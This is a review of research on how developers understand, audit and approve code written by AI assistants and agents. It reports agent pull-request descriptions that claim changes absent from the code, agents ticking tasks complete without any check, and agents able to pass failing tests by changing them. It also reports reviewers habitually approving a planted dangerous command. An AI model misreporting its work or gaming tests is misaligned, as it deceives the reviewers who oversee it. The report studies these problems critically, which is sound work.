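The evidence is mixed on whether asking the AI questions helps developers understand its code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that the developers who delegated the work scored lowest in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. *The Hidden Cost of AI Assistance*, a blog post about the same experiment, says that those who asked the AI to explain concepts maintained their learning and were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. In the agent experiment, however, the six students who asked for an explanation of the code had the lowest average of any prompting group, at 64%. The text of that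 paper says the students who copied requirements scored lowest, but its table contradicts this.

Six students are too few to show that explanations do harm, and some may have asked because they were already lost. The two kinds of question also differ, because a developer who asks how a library handles errors and then writes the code has to use the answer, while one who asks for an explanation of a finished program can just read it.

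Repeated checking most clearly distinguished the participants who understood their code better in the Copilot study. Qiao and colleagues divided their 15 participants into two groups by comprehension score. The higher-scoring group went from adding code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring group. Pasting or accepting Copilot's suggestions counted as adding code, so this habit doesn't depend on typing everything by hand. The lower-scoring group spent 24% of its time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring group.

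The type of checking probably matters as well, since someone can run a program without learning how it works. Screen recordings of the mutation experiment showed that participants ran and tested their AI-written code about as often as their own, yet they understood it less well. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially.

The agent experiment showed a similar pattern. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes automatically by sending another prompt. But the file-by-file group had also done better on an initial web programming quiz, 71% against 60%, so some of the gap may reflect what they already knew. Their 78% was still below the chatbot group's average.

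All these comparisons of habits share that problem, because participants chose how they worked, as the systematic readers did in the study by Letovsky and colleagues. Telling weaker participants to look at the code ten times might not raise their scores to the same level.

### Cognitive debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of debt to software in 1992. A team that ships immature code saves time at first but has to do extra work later. *Cognitive debt* applies the idea to what people know. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) defines it as the accumulated gap between what a person or team understands about software and what their present or future work requires them to understand.

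Under this definition, a developer can know very little about a throwaway prototype and have no debt, but knowing as little about the shop's payment code is a debt if somebody has to repair it, now or later. One developer's gap in understanding does no harm if a colleague can fill it when needed.

Researchers use the term "cognitive debt" in several senses. Oertel and colleagues study it in individuals, where it means that a person understands a system too poorly to do a specific task. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses it for the erosion of a team's shared understanding, and distinguishes it from technical debt, which lies in the code, and intent debt, the loss of recorded goals and reasons. An experiment can therefore find evidence of cognitive debt in one sense without testing for it in the other.

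Tavantzis and colleagues collected 76 practitioner sources on the subject, published between February 2025 and September 2026 and mostly articles by individual developers. These writers describe being unable to explain code they have merged. They say the gap in understanding stays hidden while tests pass and features ship, and shows up when someone has to change the code or deal with a failure. One source contrasts a ten-minute fix on a system that someone understands with "a four-hour forensic investigation when no one does". Others describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and knowledge concentrated in a few overloaded people.

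Some sources object to blaming AI, since developers have always copied code and used libraries they did not fully understand. One writer calls cognitive debt a human problem that AI amplifies. Several suggest that cognitive debt should eventually show up in measurements such as how long a team takes to recover from a failure or how often it reverts a change, but another points out that these don't measure human understanding.

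The collection shows what people are worried about, but it can't show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so they found people who had already noticed a gap in understanding or feared one. They deliberately report no counts. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after a widely read blog post by Storey. The researchers left out articles that merely repeated her argument, but her post may still have influenced many of the rest.

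### From one developer to a team

The experiments support the claim that individuals understand code less well when AI writes it for them, at least when they delegate most of the work. The practitioners' larger claims all involve colleagues, months of work, or systems too large for one person to know, none of which the experiments included.

Results for individual developers don't translate directly to teams, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team has four developers, each with a 60% chance of understanding any given part of the code well enough to repair it. If what one knows is unrelated to what the others know, nobody understands about 3% of the parts (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If working with agents lowers each developer's chance by a third, to 40%, that share rises about fivefold, to 13%.

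That figure could be close to zero if each part of the code has an owner who understands it, or as high as 60% if all four developers skip the same agent-written files. The actual figure depends on how teams divide and share their knowledge, which none of the experiments observed.

They also tested people soon after the work, so they can't show whether the gap grows over time. It might even shrink, because much of the advantage of self-written code in the mutation experiment came from remembering it, and people forget their own code too. After six months, a developer may have to work out a method they wrote almost from scratch, as they would a generated one. But someone who writes code every day keeps refreshing their understanding of the whole system, which a developer who only prompts may never form.

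Of these experiments, the study by Balepur and colleagues came closest to measuring whether understanding code less causes problems later. In a second task, the students extended their own websites by adding a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, and every student had only the limited chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent understood their code less but did about as well as the others or slightly better, because the agent had given them a better program to start from.

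When the researchers adjusted for how well the first version worked, the former agent users did worse on the second task, which the researchers take as a sign that poor understanding held them back. But this adjustment compares agent users with chatbot users whose first version worked equally well, and the chatbot users had to achieve that largely on their own. They were probably stronger programmers in ways the short quiz at the start did not capture, and they might have done better on the second task whichever tool they had used on the first.

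## Defects and security flaws that developers miss

Developers can understand most of a program and still miss a serious flaw. Researchers have studied such misses in three ways. Some ask programmers to write code with an AI assistant, then audit the result to count the remaining flaws. Others give reviewers code with planted bugs, which can show what share of flaws they find. Others ask maintainers of open-source projects to judge patches (proposed changes) that agents wrote, which shows what experts object to when they look closely.

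### Auditing code that people wrote with an assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks in which an obvious solution can be insecure. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and knew that the problems concerned security. The researchers graded each solution by hand.

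| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

In the file task, a function had to open files inside a folder called "safedir" and refuse all others. One participant asked the assistant to add that restriction and accepted a version that checked whether the path began with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/../private" passes that check, although the two dots lead back out of the folder.

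The abstract calls the assistant group's code "significantly less secure", which is stronger than the paper's statistics support. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for security training, experience and student status, the odds of a secure answer across all five tasks were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. No single task showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

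The database result is also uncertain. According to the paper's text, 36% of answers written with the assistant and 7% of those written without it were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field such as a name. The paper's table gives the second figure as 21%, and in that case the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring result in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, where programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can let an attacker crash or hijack a program. Half of the students received suggestions from a Codex model. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading anonymised copies of the code together and marking the security flaws.

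Among functions that passed the basic tests, the assisted group had 22% fewer severe flaws per line than the other students. The paper's headline claim is more cautious, stating that the assisted group's rate was no more than 10% higher. The 10% is a margin the researchers chose, not an increase they measured. It comes from a test borrowed from medicine, which checks whether a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit.

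Counting flaws per line makes the group that writes longer code look better, and students with the assistant wrote about 281 lines on average, compared with about 248 for the others. Their code had slightly more severe flaws per compiled function (2.2 against 2.1). They also finished more functions, so a reviewer would have had 451 severe flaws to find in their compiled functions, 56% more than the 290 in the other group's.

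The two experiments differ in enough ways to explain their conflicting results. Perry and colleagues' only task in C also showed no clear disadvantage for the assistant. In the shopping list program, people and the model made mistakes at about the same rate. Participants typed 60% of the assisted group's code themselves, and that portion contained 63% of the group's flaws. For encryption and signing, however, the assistant often picked a library whose documentation warns that it is insecure. Participants who had to search the web for a library were probably more likely to see the warning.

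Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's agents and most participants were students. They did show that people keep flaws they had a chance to remove. In the shopping list study, 20% of the assisted group's flaws were in suggestions that students had accepted and then edited, compared with 16% in suggestions they had left unedited.

### Professionals with later models

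Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, repeated the basic design with 44 professional freelancers. Each completed one Java task with a version of Copilot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program read the number of unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's permission. The researchers told participants that their code would be graded on both correctness and security.

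Copilot helped people produce working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 participants succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it. But two researchers who checked the working and nearly working solutions found none fully secure, whether or not they were written with Copilot. In the connection task, for example, nobody's code checked that the certificate it received belonged to the server the program meant to reach, so an attacker with a certificate for another site could impersonate that server.

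Every solution failed, so the experiment can't show whether Copilot makes fully secure code more or less common. Individual mistakes were about as common with Copilot as without it. For instance, 19 of 22 people without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it either used an outdated encryption standard or left the choice to the system's defaults.

These participants knew that someone would check their code for security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, didn't mention security in the task descriptions, to see who would think of it unprompted. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about their security habits, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each engineer chose between adding a feature that updates user profiles, setting up a new project, and debugging a file upload function that mixed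 up different users' files, and one engineer did all three.

Only two of the 14 engineers caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One, working on the profile feature, read the agent's code and noticed that it took the user's identity from the request instead of from the logged-in session. "There is no check for that, so any user can update the profile," the engineer said. The online shop's cancellation code had almost exactly the same flaw. After the agent fixed the file upload bug, the other engineer asked it whether any security concerns remained. The agent raised the risk of attackers flooding the service with requests, which the engineer admitted not having thought of.

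The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained vulnerabilities. The researchers had just interviewed them about security, which should have made them more alert, and some had named the relevant type of vulnerability minutes earlier. According to most of the paper, none of the 14 asked the agent for secure code at the start, but one passage implies that two did.

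"Two of 14" is not a detection rate for any particular flaw, because only six of the engineers worked on the profile feature and the other eight could not have noticed its missing check. The engineers also had nothing at stake. One who accepted the agent's output said he would not have been satisfied with it "in actual job life".

### Reviewing code with planted bugs

In an audit, the author of the code also checks it, and the researchers don't know in advance which defects it contains. Planting bugs in code that other developers review avoids both problems. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, for 1,788 reviews in all. One piece contained four planted bugs, two contained two each, and one contained none. The researchers randomly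 varied whether the accompanying message said the author had used AI and whether it listed the author as an entry-level or principal engineer.

The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. Some may not have noticed the label, since reviewers mentioned AI in only 12% of their written feedback on labelled code, compared with 3% on unlabelled code. But they rated identical code as lower quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to an entry-level engineer.

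The researchers did not analyse whether a reviewer found a particular bug, though they mention that some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs. Partway through the study, they began requiring at least one comment per review. After that, a comment on the bug-free code was not necessarily a false alarm, because even a reviewer who correctly saw nothing wrong had to write something.

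An experiment by Singh and others appears better suited to measuring detection. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists it as a related study in which 385 developers accepted or rejected correct and incorrect revisions labeled as human or AI, but the list does not include the results.

The mutation experiment by Oertel and colleagues is still the most direct measure of fault detection. Participants found about two-thirds of the faults in short programs they had never seen.

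An ordinary reviewer would probably find fewer faults. Participants in that experiment knew the code contained faults, and their only task was to find them in a single method short enough to read several times.

The students who judged the six jFreeChart fixes reached the correct verdict 60% to 70% of the time, but a student could score in that range without finding any bugs. If four of the six fixes were correct, for example, a student who approved all six without reading them would score 67%.

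### Patches that passed the tests but not the maintainers

The flaws that agents actually produce may be harder or easier to spot than planted bugs. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The patches were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that collects real problems reported to open-source projects and grades each proposed fix by running tests.

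The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub, as they would a normal pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They could accept it or request changes, and had to give a main reason if they requested changes. The researchers told them that the patches had passed tests but did not provide the projects' usual automated checks, and asked them not to hold missing tests against a patch.

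The maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. The researchers took this as a sign of how much reviewers vary and scaled the AI results to match, so a 34% acceptance rate for a model's patches would become 50%. After this adjustment, they estimate that about half of the AI patches that pass the tests would still not be merged.

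The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that the 32% refusal rate for human fixes is all noise. Some of those refusals may be correct, because the original reviewers missed something or the projects' standards have risen since. The maintainers may also have recognised a few human fixes, which would have raised the acceptance rate for human work.

The comparison also favours the human patches because their authors could respond to review comments before the project merged them, while the models had a single attempt with no feedback. The study therefore shows that passing tests is weak evidence that a patch is ready to merge, but it doesn't show that agents write worse first drafts than people do.

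Maintainers' reasons for refusing AI patches fell into three main groups:

- the patch did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs of its own;
- it broke other code in the project;
- it worked but was badly written, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two count as defects here, and their share varied by model. Maintainers reported more failures to solve the problem in patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet than in those by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because more of the newer model's patches passed the tests without being right. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the refusal rates may be out of date for current agents.

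The tests wrongly failed few patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 reported problems, and found an acceptable patch for only one of the problems.

These figures come from experts who were paid by the hour, could earn a bonus for good reviews, and knew the project well. Reviewers with a queue of other work would probably find less. The maintainers may also have missed flaws, since nobody checked the patches they accepted.

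### Which flaws get through

The security audits most often found missing checks. In the shopping list program, the most common flaw in either group was using a pointer (the memory address of a piece of data) without first checking that it pointed to anything. None of the working Gmail programs included the random value that ties a login response to its request and stops an attacker from inserting their own response. The engineer who caught the missing identity check in the profile feature was the exception in these studies.

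Running the program rarely exposes a missing check, as with the shop's cancellation feature. One participant in Perry and colleagues' experiment wrote tests for the message-signing code, saw them pass and submitted it, although the library it used made the signature insecure. The participant failed at the judgement step, one of the four steps from reading to acting.

Wrong assumptions are harder to count because they can look like ordinary working code. In the shopping list program, students' code had to store an item name supplied by another part of the program. Many stored only the address of the name, which assumes that the other part will never erase it. Of the 24 assisted students who made this mistake, 17 first got it from a model suggestion. Another student accepted a function that wrote an item's description into a block of memory without checking that it would fit. The limit was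 defined near the top of the same file, far from the function.

The maintainers' refusals are the best evidence of faults that spread to other code. Some of the patches they refused solved the reported problem but caused a failure elsewhere in the project, as when reordering the shop's list of orders broke the loyalty discount. The changes were also small, as the human fixes for the same problems averaged about 17 changed lines. The planted-bug and mutation experiments used short, separate pieces of code, so they can't measure how often reviewers miss such faults.

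Missing checks may not be the flaws people miss most in general. Security auditors find many of them because they work from lists of known protections and look for the ones that are absent. Those lists don't cover wrong business rules, such as a discount that applies to the wrong customers.

### How sure people were when they were wrong

In most of these studies, people whose code was insecure did not realise it. Mousavi and colleagues asked participants after each task whether they agreed with "I believe that I solved this task securely." No solution was fully secure, but only 3 of the 44 disagreed after working with Copilot and 8 after working without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The scale had a neutral option, so some of the others may have been unsure, but the researchers report that most expressed confidence.

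Perry and colleagues found that participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it. This was true on every task, including the four on which the assisted group did worse. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant agreed more strongly that it was secure (3.5 on average) than those without it (2.0). People who doubt their code may ask someone else to look at it, so people with unfounded confidence may skip that review as well as their own.

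Participants who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On the file task, those with secure answers rated their trust in it at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. Distrust may have made the secure group check more carefully, or they may have known enough about security to see what was wrong with the suggestions. There is some support for the second explanation, since participants with security experience copied the assistant's output much less often than those without it on the encryption task (9% against 22%) and the database task (7% against 25%).

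## How fluent code, summaries and passing tests raise confidence

Participants in the security experiments were often confident in insecure code. Some of that confidence may come from how finished the code looks. Agarwal and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged code by whether it was readable, seemed plausible or passed tests, rather than by whether it was correct.

### Cues that used to take effort

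Reviewers can't trace every line, so they look for signs that the author took care, such as consistent names, helpful comments, a thorough description and passing tests. These signs are informative when a person wrote the code because they take effort. Someone who spent an hour writing tests, for example, has probably thought about how the code could fail. An agent can produce all of these signs in seconds, even when the code is wrong.

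Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 changes are sound. Human authors add a thorough description and new tests to 90% of their sound changes but only 30% of their flawed ones, so a change with both has about a 92% chance of being sound (72 of 78). If an equally reliable agent adds both to 95% of its changes, whether sound or flawed, a change with both still has only an 80% chance of being sound. A reviewer who judges the agent's changes by the human pattern will assume that about one in 13 of them is flawed, when the actual rate is one in five.

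The reviewer also loses a warning sign, because a person's carelessness often shows in the change, whereas the agent's flawed changes look like its sound ones. In this example, human authors leave out at least one of the cues in 22 of their 100 changes, and 14 of those 22 are flawed.

### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

Psychologists call the ease of taking in information *processing fluency*, and people tend to mistake that ease for a sign that the information is true. In an experiment published in 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz asked participants to judge whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Some statements appeared in colours that were easy to read against a white background, and others in colours that were hard to read. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the others.

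This result probably applies only partly to code review. The participants judged isolated facts they couldn't look up, while a reviewer can run the code or trace what it does. Readability is also a fair reason to like code, since clear code is easier to check and maintain. Fluency should mislead reviewers most when they have little else to go on, such as when they skim an unfamiliar file before a deadline.

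The closest experiment with programmers varied only whether the AI's code had comments. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 people first spent up to ten minutes solving a short JavaScript problem alone. They then saw ChatGPT's solution, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked in a final answer. Answers from people who saw the commented version matched the AI's code more closely, by about a third of a standard deviation, with comments excluded from the comparison. Participants' stated attitudes to AI did not predict how closely their answers matched.

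The experiment can't show that comments make people accept bad code, because every solution was correct. Comments may also have persuaded people by helping them understand the code. And ChatGPT wrote the two versions from separate prompts, so the code itself may have differed. But Li and colleagues cite work by Börstler and Paech in which even poor comments made code seem more readable, which suggests that part of the effect doesn't depend on the comments' content.

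*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), by Singh and others, reports an experiment in which developers accepted or rejected correct and incorrect revisions. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether it was labeled as human or AI. They detected no effect from the label, but participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex.

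This seems to contradict the fluency account, in which hard-to-read code should make people less confident. One explanation is that reviewers who can't easily work out the answer fall back on the suggestion in front of them, which they can accept with one click. If so, the riskiest combination would be complicated code with a clear, confident summary. Researchers do not seem to have tested this, for example by giving reviewers the same faulty change with a confident summary, a hedged summary or no summary, and counting approvals.

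### Tidy code that repeats existing code

Agents can write clean code that a team would not want. Suppose the online shop already has a function that checks whether an order is less than thirty minutes old, and the agent building the cancellation feature writes a second one that also works. If the shop later extends the limit to an hour, a developer may update one function and overlook the other.

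Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this kind of repetition in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar behaviour get similar lists even if they are written differently. They compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the project and kept the highest similarity score. That score averaged 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's. In a wider set of Python projects, the two groups hardly differed on the usual measures, such as lines added and number of branches.

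Both averages are low, given that each score is the best match in a whole codebase. Many pull requests may have scored zero because they added no functions, although Huang and colleagues do not explain how they handled such cases. If so, part of the gap could exist only because agents add new functions more often.

Huang and colleagues used a model that classifies emotions to analyze human reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work scored higher on neutrality, joy and sadness, while those on people's work scored higher on anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues call this a blind spot, arguing that reviewers become less vigilant when code looks plausible and passes its tests, so they don't notice the repetition.

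The researchers did not check whether reviewers were calmer about the pull requests that repeated the most code, so their data don't link the two findings. A calm comment can also still be a demanding one, and people may see little point in getting angry at a machine. Duma and colleagues found that some human comments on agents' work are just instructions to AI tools. These will usually read as neutral.

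Reviewers can miss repeated code even when it isn't polished, because the older function is normally in a file that the diff doesn't show. Some reviewers are aware of the problem. *Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 158 of them explained in their own words why AI-written pull requests are harder to approve than human-written ones. Of these, 43 mentioned needless complexity, duplication or maintenance problems. One wrote that duplication is hard to review within "the small context of just files changed".

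### Descriptions that don't match the change

Agents usually write the pull request description as well as the code. A false description could reassure a reviewer about the very thing that needs checking, for instance by stating that the shop's cancellation code confirms who owns the order.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents matched the code. The score compares the length of the description with the size of the change, the file types it mentions with those that changed, and its wording with the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly did not match the code.

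The real share of misaligned descriptions is probably higher. Two researchers tested the score by reading 600 pull requests, and their reported accuracy figures imply that they judged 42 descriptions clearly misaligned. The score flagged 23 of these and wrongly flagged eight others. If it missed mismatches at the same rate across the full dataset, about 4.6% of all descriptions would be misaligned. That estimate is probably too high, because flagged descriptions were about three times as common in the test sample as in the full dataset.

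The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes that the pull request did not contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or placeholder text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests whose descriptions clearly did not match the change, and 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from GitHub's Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched descriptions. Projects accepted only 3.4% of those pull requests. For the other four agents, the published figures work out at about 62% acceptance with a mismatch and 82% without one, so the overall gap may overstate how often reviewers notice false descriptions and reject the change in response.

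Many of Copilot's cases were probably abandoned drafts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Mismatched pull requests drew an average of 0.37 comments, compared with 0.64 for others, though one would expect them to draw more if reviewers were spotting false claims and objecting to them. But mismatched pull requests were still less likely to be accepted after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so reviewers may catch some of them.

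Descriptions that plainly don't match the code seem uncommon. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared the meaning of agents' descriptions with the meaning of their diffs and found that the two generally matched. That comparison can't test whether a single sentence is accurate, though. "Customers can cancel their orders within thirty minutes" would closely match the shop's flawed code. Agents also tend to describe what they changed more than why, according to research on commit messages that Agarwal and colleagues cite, and reviewers need the reason to judge whether a change is right.

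A description's layout may matter too. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, analysed 33,596 pull requests by the same five agents. Only OpenAI's Codex often organised its descriptions with headings and lists. Projects merged 82.6% of its pull requests, the highest rate of the five, and half of its merged or closed pull requests reached that point within about a minute. A minute is too short for a proper review, so in many cases the developer who prompted Codex had probably checked the code beforehand or did not intend to check it. Codex also made smaller changes than most of the others. The study compares only five agents, which also differ in their users and kinds of task, so it can't isolate the effect of layout.

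### Tasks marked complete without a check

Many agents keep a to-do list and tick off items as they work. Developers may take a fully ticked list as a record of finished work, but a tick shows only that the agent marked the item complete.

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined logs from 45 working sessions with coding agents between April and October 2026. Agents marked 322 to-dos complete after editing code. For 186 of these (57.8%), the log contained no check, such as a test run, after the edit and before the agent marked the to-do complete.

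Some of these items got a check later. If an agent changed three files, ticked three items and then ran the tests once, that would count as three unchecked completions. The researchers therefore also looked at whole episodes, each running from one human request to the next. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). This figure is more useful for a developer who reads the result only at the end of an episode.

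Both numbers depend on a program that classifies which actions count as checks. The researchers audited its classifications and corrected the episode estimate for its errors, but the 57.8% appears to be an uncorrected count. The uncorrected episode rate ranged from 25.1% to 42.1% across four versions of the program. All 45 sessions seem to come from the researchers' own work at Intel.

Whether an item was checked does not establish whether it is correct. *Soei* measured what agents did before they claimed to be finished, but did not test the code or examine whether anyone relied on the ticks. The logs do contain a few plainer errors. Of 3,548 file changes that agents requested, 40 never took effect, but a developer who watched only the requests would have assumed they all had.

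### Tests and code from the same agent

Passing tests became a standard cue for reviewers as pull requests spread. Kamalı and colleagues describe how busy projects began to require a successful build and passing tests before anyone reviewed a change. In one study they cite, over 90% of the GitHub projects analysed had automated checks that posted their results on the pull request. Maintainers could then leave simple faults to the checks and concentrate on design. Developers may now rely on tests for more than catching simple faults. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and others in which developers who found unfamiliar agent code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

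What a passing test shows depends partly on who decided what to test. For the shop's cancellation feature, the agent might write this:

```
def test_customer_can_cancel_within_limit():
    customer = make_customer()
    order = place_order(customer, minutes_ago=10)
    log_in(customer)
    cancel_order(order.number)
    assert order.status == "cancelled"
```

The test passes, and so would a second one that tries to cancel after 31 minutes. To expose the flaw, a test has to log in as a different customer, and an agent that left out the ownership check is unlikely to write that test. The tests show that the code matches the agent's interpretation of the request.

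Tests written by the same agent still help catch slips, such as a reversed comparison that lets customers cancel only after the thirty minutes are up, but they are weak against misunderstandings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 changes contain a slip and another 10 rest on a misunderstanding. If tests that someone else wrote from the requirements catch 80% of both, 84 changes pass and 4 of them are flawed, or about 5%. If the agent's own tests catch 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings, 91 changes reach the reviewer with the same green tick and 11 of them are flawed, or about 12%.

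A single passing result can also cover both tests that the team wrote before the change and tests added with it. The older tests don't depend on the agent's reading of the request, and they mainly show whether the change broke something that used to work. The new tests usually cover the new behaviour, where a misunderstanding is most likely. An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test, so reviewers have reason to look closely at any changes to existing tests.

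Developers can find out whether a new test checks anything by making a small deliberate change to the code, called a mutation. If someone deletes a thirty-minute limit and every test still passes, no test checks that limit. Mutation does not help with a missing ownership check, because there is no line to delete.

There is little direct evidence of how often agents' own tests mislead reviewers. In the *Plausible Is Not Enough* survey, 25 of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including shallow tests. Some reviewers have therefore noticed the problem, but the survey doesn't measure how common it is. Passing human-written tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is acceptable either, since maintainers refused many patches that had passed a benchmark's tests.

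### Reviewers who distrust polish

Many reviewers report that they already discount fluent code, summaries and passing tests. Survey respondents answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in the AI-written ones, while 10.9% reported more. Respondents also picked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it, and what they do when they can't verify part of it in time.

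| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced by tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Convinced by own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Convinced by an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Blocks approval until the uncertainty is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The drop for explanations could be due to chance. When reviewing AI-written changes, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic, compared with 52.1% for human-written changes. They seem to examine the tests rather than accept them as proof that the code is correct. Among the activities that take up their review time, they also ranked understanding the description lower and running the code higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 46 (29.1%) described code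 that looks right but isn't.

If reviewers behave this way, polish should do less harm than the fluency account predicts. But these are self-reports, and asking people about human and AI work side by side encourages them to report a difference. In the two largest experiments that varied the authorship label, by Butler and colleagues and by Singh and others, the label had no detectable effect on how people judged the code.

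Reviewers can discount an agent's polish only if they know that an agent wrote the change. Most of the agents' pull requests in Manji's repository had no marker showing that an agent wrote them. On a team like that, a reviewer may take an agent's tidy code and thorough description as signs of a colleague's care.

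## How past success lowers scrutiny

Past success with an agent can reduce a reviewer's scrutiny as much as a polished change can. Whether checking less is a mistake depends on how good the agent is, and reviewers who check less also learn less about how good it is. Researchers studied this problem in people who supervise aircraft systems and other automatic equipment long before coding agents existed.

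### Monitoring equipment that usually works

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated system for attention. Both novices and experts showed it, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias led people to miss problems that an imperfect aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions did not prevent it, and it affected both individuals and teams.

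Parasuraman and Riley list workload and a system's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how people monitor the system. People tend to watch a system less closely the more dependable it is, so they may be least prepared for a failure when failures are rare.

A developer who reviews one agent's change while writing other code or running two more agents is working in conditions that produce complacency. If the findings carry over, seniority won't prevent it, and a reminder to be careful will do little.

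Findings about operators who monitor automated systems may apply only partly to code review. Reviewers choose when to read a finished change and put their names to the verdict, which may make them more attentive than operators watching a dial. But a flaw in code can stay hidden for months, so careless reviewers may get less correction than careless operators.

People can also look less because their trust matches the system's reliability. Telling this apart from complacency requires some measure of how often the system fails, as well as records of how much people look.

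### A dangerous command after fifty harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so the right answer was known. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

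Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with habituation, but about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

The decline may not be entirely due to repetition. Anthropic's account doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous request, or how many testers had already seen 50 requests. Testers who reached 50 may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check by default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

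Anthropic reports that in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate isn't strong evidence of rubber-stamping, because most requests are harmless and approving them is correct. The rejected plans suggest that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. They may pay more attention to plans because they see them while deciding what to build, though they can also reject a plan as a matter of taste.

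All of this evidence concerns how people approve agents' actions, which may be a poor guide to how they read diffs. Wu and colleagues found that many people who review code carefully also approve actions with little scrutiny.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

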